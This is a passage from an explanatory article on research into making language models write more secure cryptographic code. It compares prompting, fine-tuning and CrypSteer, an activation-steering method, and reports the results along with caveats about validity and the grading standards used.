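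The list of practices covered input checking, cross-site scripting and other general topics, but not password hashing. With that list, GPT-4.1 did poorly on the task about protecting credentials. A prompt the model had written itself worked better, possibly because it was longer and more detailed. In a smaller experiment, a prompt naming the exact functions to use worked about as well as the model's own prompt for some Python tasks, but it led two of the three models tested to produce worse Java code than they did with no help.

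All these reductions are far larger than the 2.5 points that CIPHER's narrower secure prompts achieved.

The fine-tuning result needs more caution. Each model trained on only 54 examples per language, but those examples were secure answers to the same ten unfinished programs that the researchers later used as the test. CodeQL also helped approve the training examples and score the results. To check whether the models had learned anything more general, the researchers wrote three new programs with weaknesses of the same types. GPT-4.1 reduced the severity of weaknesses by 83% on the new Python programs, compared with 74% on the matching old ones. DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B did worse on the new Java programs, with a reduction of 61% compared with 79%. Some of the improvement therefore carries over to new code, at least for familiar kinds of weakness.

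According to the study's conclusion, fine-tuning reduced weaknesses by an average of 82%. The reduction in its tables is about 80%, and only when each weakness is weighted by severity. The number of flawed programs fell by 65%.

Secure code also has to work, so the researchers ran tests written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. For the four fine-tuned models, the average pass rate fell from 92% to 90% in Python and from 86% to 71% in Go, although Go had the largest security improvement. The researchers don't report how many programs both passed the tests and had no weaknesses, and a broken program may have fewer places for a scanner to find a weakness.

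The results are encouraging for password hashing. But none of the ten tasks involved choosing a random number generator, so the results don't show whether 54 examples would teach a model to use `secrets`.

### How CrypSteer changes a model's code

In their October 2026 experiment comparing the same correction across languages, Lu and colleagues also tested CrypSteer, their method for changing what models write without retraining them or altering the prompt.

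A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of a few thousand numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, influence which token the model writes next. CrypSteer adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer, which makes secure choices more likely.

To find that list, Lu and colleagues first collected 12,000 programs written by GPT models, 300 for each combination of four languages and ten kinds of misuse. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each program in a secure and an insecure version that differed in only one cryptographic choice. For a program that needed random bytes, the secure version might call `secrets.token_bytes(32)` and the insecure one `random.randbytes(32)`. Each pair came in four forms, with the choice made in a named variable or directly in the call, and with or without a helper function, for a total of 48,000 pairs.

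Each of the five models under test then read all the programs. For each version, the researchers averaged the activations over the program's tokens at one middle layer. They subtracted the insecure average from the secure one and averaged the four forms:

dᵢ = h̄ᵢ(secure) − h̄ᵢ(insecure)

The result, dᵢ, is the repair vector for program i. It records how the model's activations change when the code becomes secure.

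CrypSteer divides each of the 12,000 repair vectors by its length before averaging them into a shared direction. Without this step, a few kinds of repair would dominate the average, because the vectors differ greatly in length. Depending on the model, the longest average for a language and type of misuse was 14 to 23 times the shortest. For example, the average of (10, 1) and (0, 1) is (5, 1), which points almost the same way as the longer vector. Dividing each vector by its length first gives roughly (0.995, 0.1) and (0, 1). Their average is about (0.5, 0.55), so both repairs have equal influence.

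CrypSteer then finds the line through the origin that best fits all the shortened vectors uᵢ. It does this by choosing the vector v of length 1 that maximises

(1/N) Σ (uᵢ · v)²

where N is 12,000 and uᵢ · v measures how far repair i points along v. Because of the square, a repair pointing the opposite way counts just as much. The method therefore also computes nine further directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones, and considers both ends of all ten. It keeps the one that agrees on average with the repairs for the most kinds of misuse. This was the first direction for four models and the second for Qwen2.5 7B.

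As a check, the researchers recomputed the direction from 70% of the programs. It pointed the same way as 89% to 98% of the repairs in the remaining 30%, depending on the model.

While the model writes a program, CrypSteer changes the activations h at the chosen layer for each new token:

h′ = h + ασv

σ measures how much activations vary between programs in that model, and α sets the strength. The main test used α = 1. Setting α to −1 reverses the direction and lowers security in all five models.

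### More secure programs, at some cost in valid code

Each model wrote 6,000 programs with CrypSteer and 6,000 without it, from 200 prompts covering every combination of language and misuse. A program counted as secure if it got the one choice being tested right. It counted as valid if it passed structural checks, such as whether it used real functions. The researchers didn't run the programs, so a valid program may not work.

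| Model | Secure | Valid | Secure and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% → 77.1% | 72.7% → 69.5% | 47.5% → 57.2% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% → 56.7% | 37.9% → 39.3% | 21.3% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2% → 67.0% | 74.7% → 72.0% | 44.8% → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 64.2% → 69.5% | 73.8% → 72.2% | 50.6% → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite (16B) | 61.9% → 68.7% | 89.1% → 86.9% | 55.8% → 60.9% |

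The share of secure programs rose by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points. The share of valid programs fell by 1.67 to 3.17 points in four models and rose by 1.38 points in CodeGemma. The share of programs that were both secure and valid, the only ones a developer can use, rose by 2.32 to 9.67 points, though the increase for Qwen2.5 Coder was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Doubling the steering strength to α = 2 gave worse results in four models because they wrote fewer valid programs.

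CrypSteer appears to generalise to languages and misuses left out of its calculation. With both the target language and the target misuse excluded, the share of secure programs still rose by 4.5 to 13.4 percentage points.

Its results for Python, and for random values in all four languages, come from the study's appendix.

| Model | Python: secure | Python: secure and valid | Random values: secure | Random values: secure and valid |
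|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% → 80.5% | 64.2% → 71.7% | 58.0% → 62.8% | 46.8% → 50.7% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 31.9% → 40.0% | 17.5% → 23.5% | 62.3% → 65.0% | 41.8% → 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.9% → 66.2% | 48.3% → 60.7% | 58.5% → 63.0% | 51.0% → 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 61.3% → 63.7% | 58.6% → 60.9% | 63.8% → 65.5% | 48.2% → 51.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite | 60.8% → 69.1% | 56.7% → 63.7% | 68.7% → 70.7% | 60.5% → 61.0% |

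The results for Python were comparatively good. Three of the five models wrote more valid Python with CrypSteer than without it, and the other two dropped by less than 1.5 points.

The gains for random values were much smaller, at 1.7 to 4.8 percentage points. Each percentage compared is based on 600 programs. If the programs were independent, a difference of up to about 5.5 points could easily arise by chance, so none of the five gains is convincing alone, though all are in the same direction. Even with CrypSteer, 29% to 37% of the programs were not clearly secure. The researchers don't give a separate result for random values in Python, which would be based on only 150 programs per model.

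A direction calculated only from repairs to random number generators did worse. It lowered the share of secure programs in all five models, even though it was meant to fix the same mistake as those repairs. Lu and colleagues think a direction from one kind of repair may also pick up irrelevant details of the surrounding code, which average out when the direction is calculated from many kinds.

The shared direction doesn't help with every mistake either. It raised Llama's share of secure programs from 74.0% to 94.5% for broken hash functions, but lowered DeepSeek's from 68.8% to 62.8% for constant salts. Even with CrypSteer, no model avoided hard-coded passwords in more than 49% of the relevant programs, so developers would still have to check the output.

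Steering methods also need access to the model's activations. A company can use CrypSteer with an open model or one it built itself, but customers who use a commercial model through a website or API can't. Lu and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 16 billion parameters, so the effect on much larger commercial models is unknown.

### What CrypSteer counts as secure

The percentages also depend on a fairly lenient standard. Lu and colleagues accept PBKDF2 with only 1,000 iterations, as well as AES in CBC or counter mode without authentication, which Manolov and colleagues count as a flaw.

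These rules affect three of the ten kinds of misuse: ECB mode, constant IVs and low iteration counts. Excluding those three would change the average gain in secure programs from 5.3–15.0 points to 3.9–16.2, with slightly higher gains for three models and lower gains for the two Qwen models. The improvement doesn't depend on the lenient rules, because most of it comes from choices that CIPHER would also count as better, such as longer keys and random salts.

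Lu and colleagues check only one choice in each program, so many of the programs they count as secure would fail CIPHER's test.

CrypSteer's training pairs have the same limitation. In the pairs for encryption modes, the insecure version uses ECB and the secure version uses CBC. Some other pairs use AES-GCM, but in both versions, so subtracting one from the other cancels out authentication. The steering direction was therefore computed without any examples of adding authentication. Training on pairs that replace CBC with AES-GCM would show whether CrypSteer can also reduce the most common flaw in CIPHER's results.
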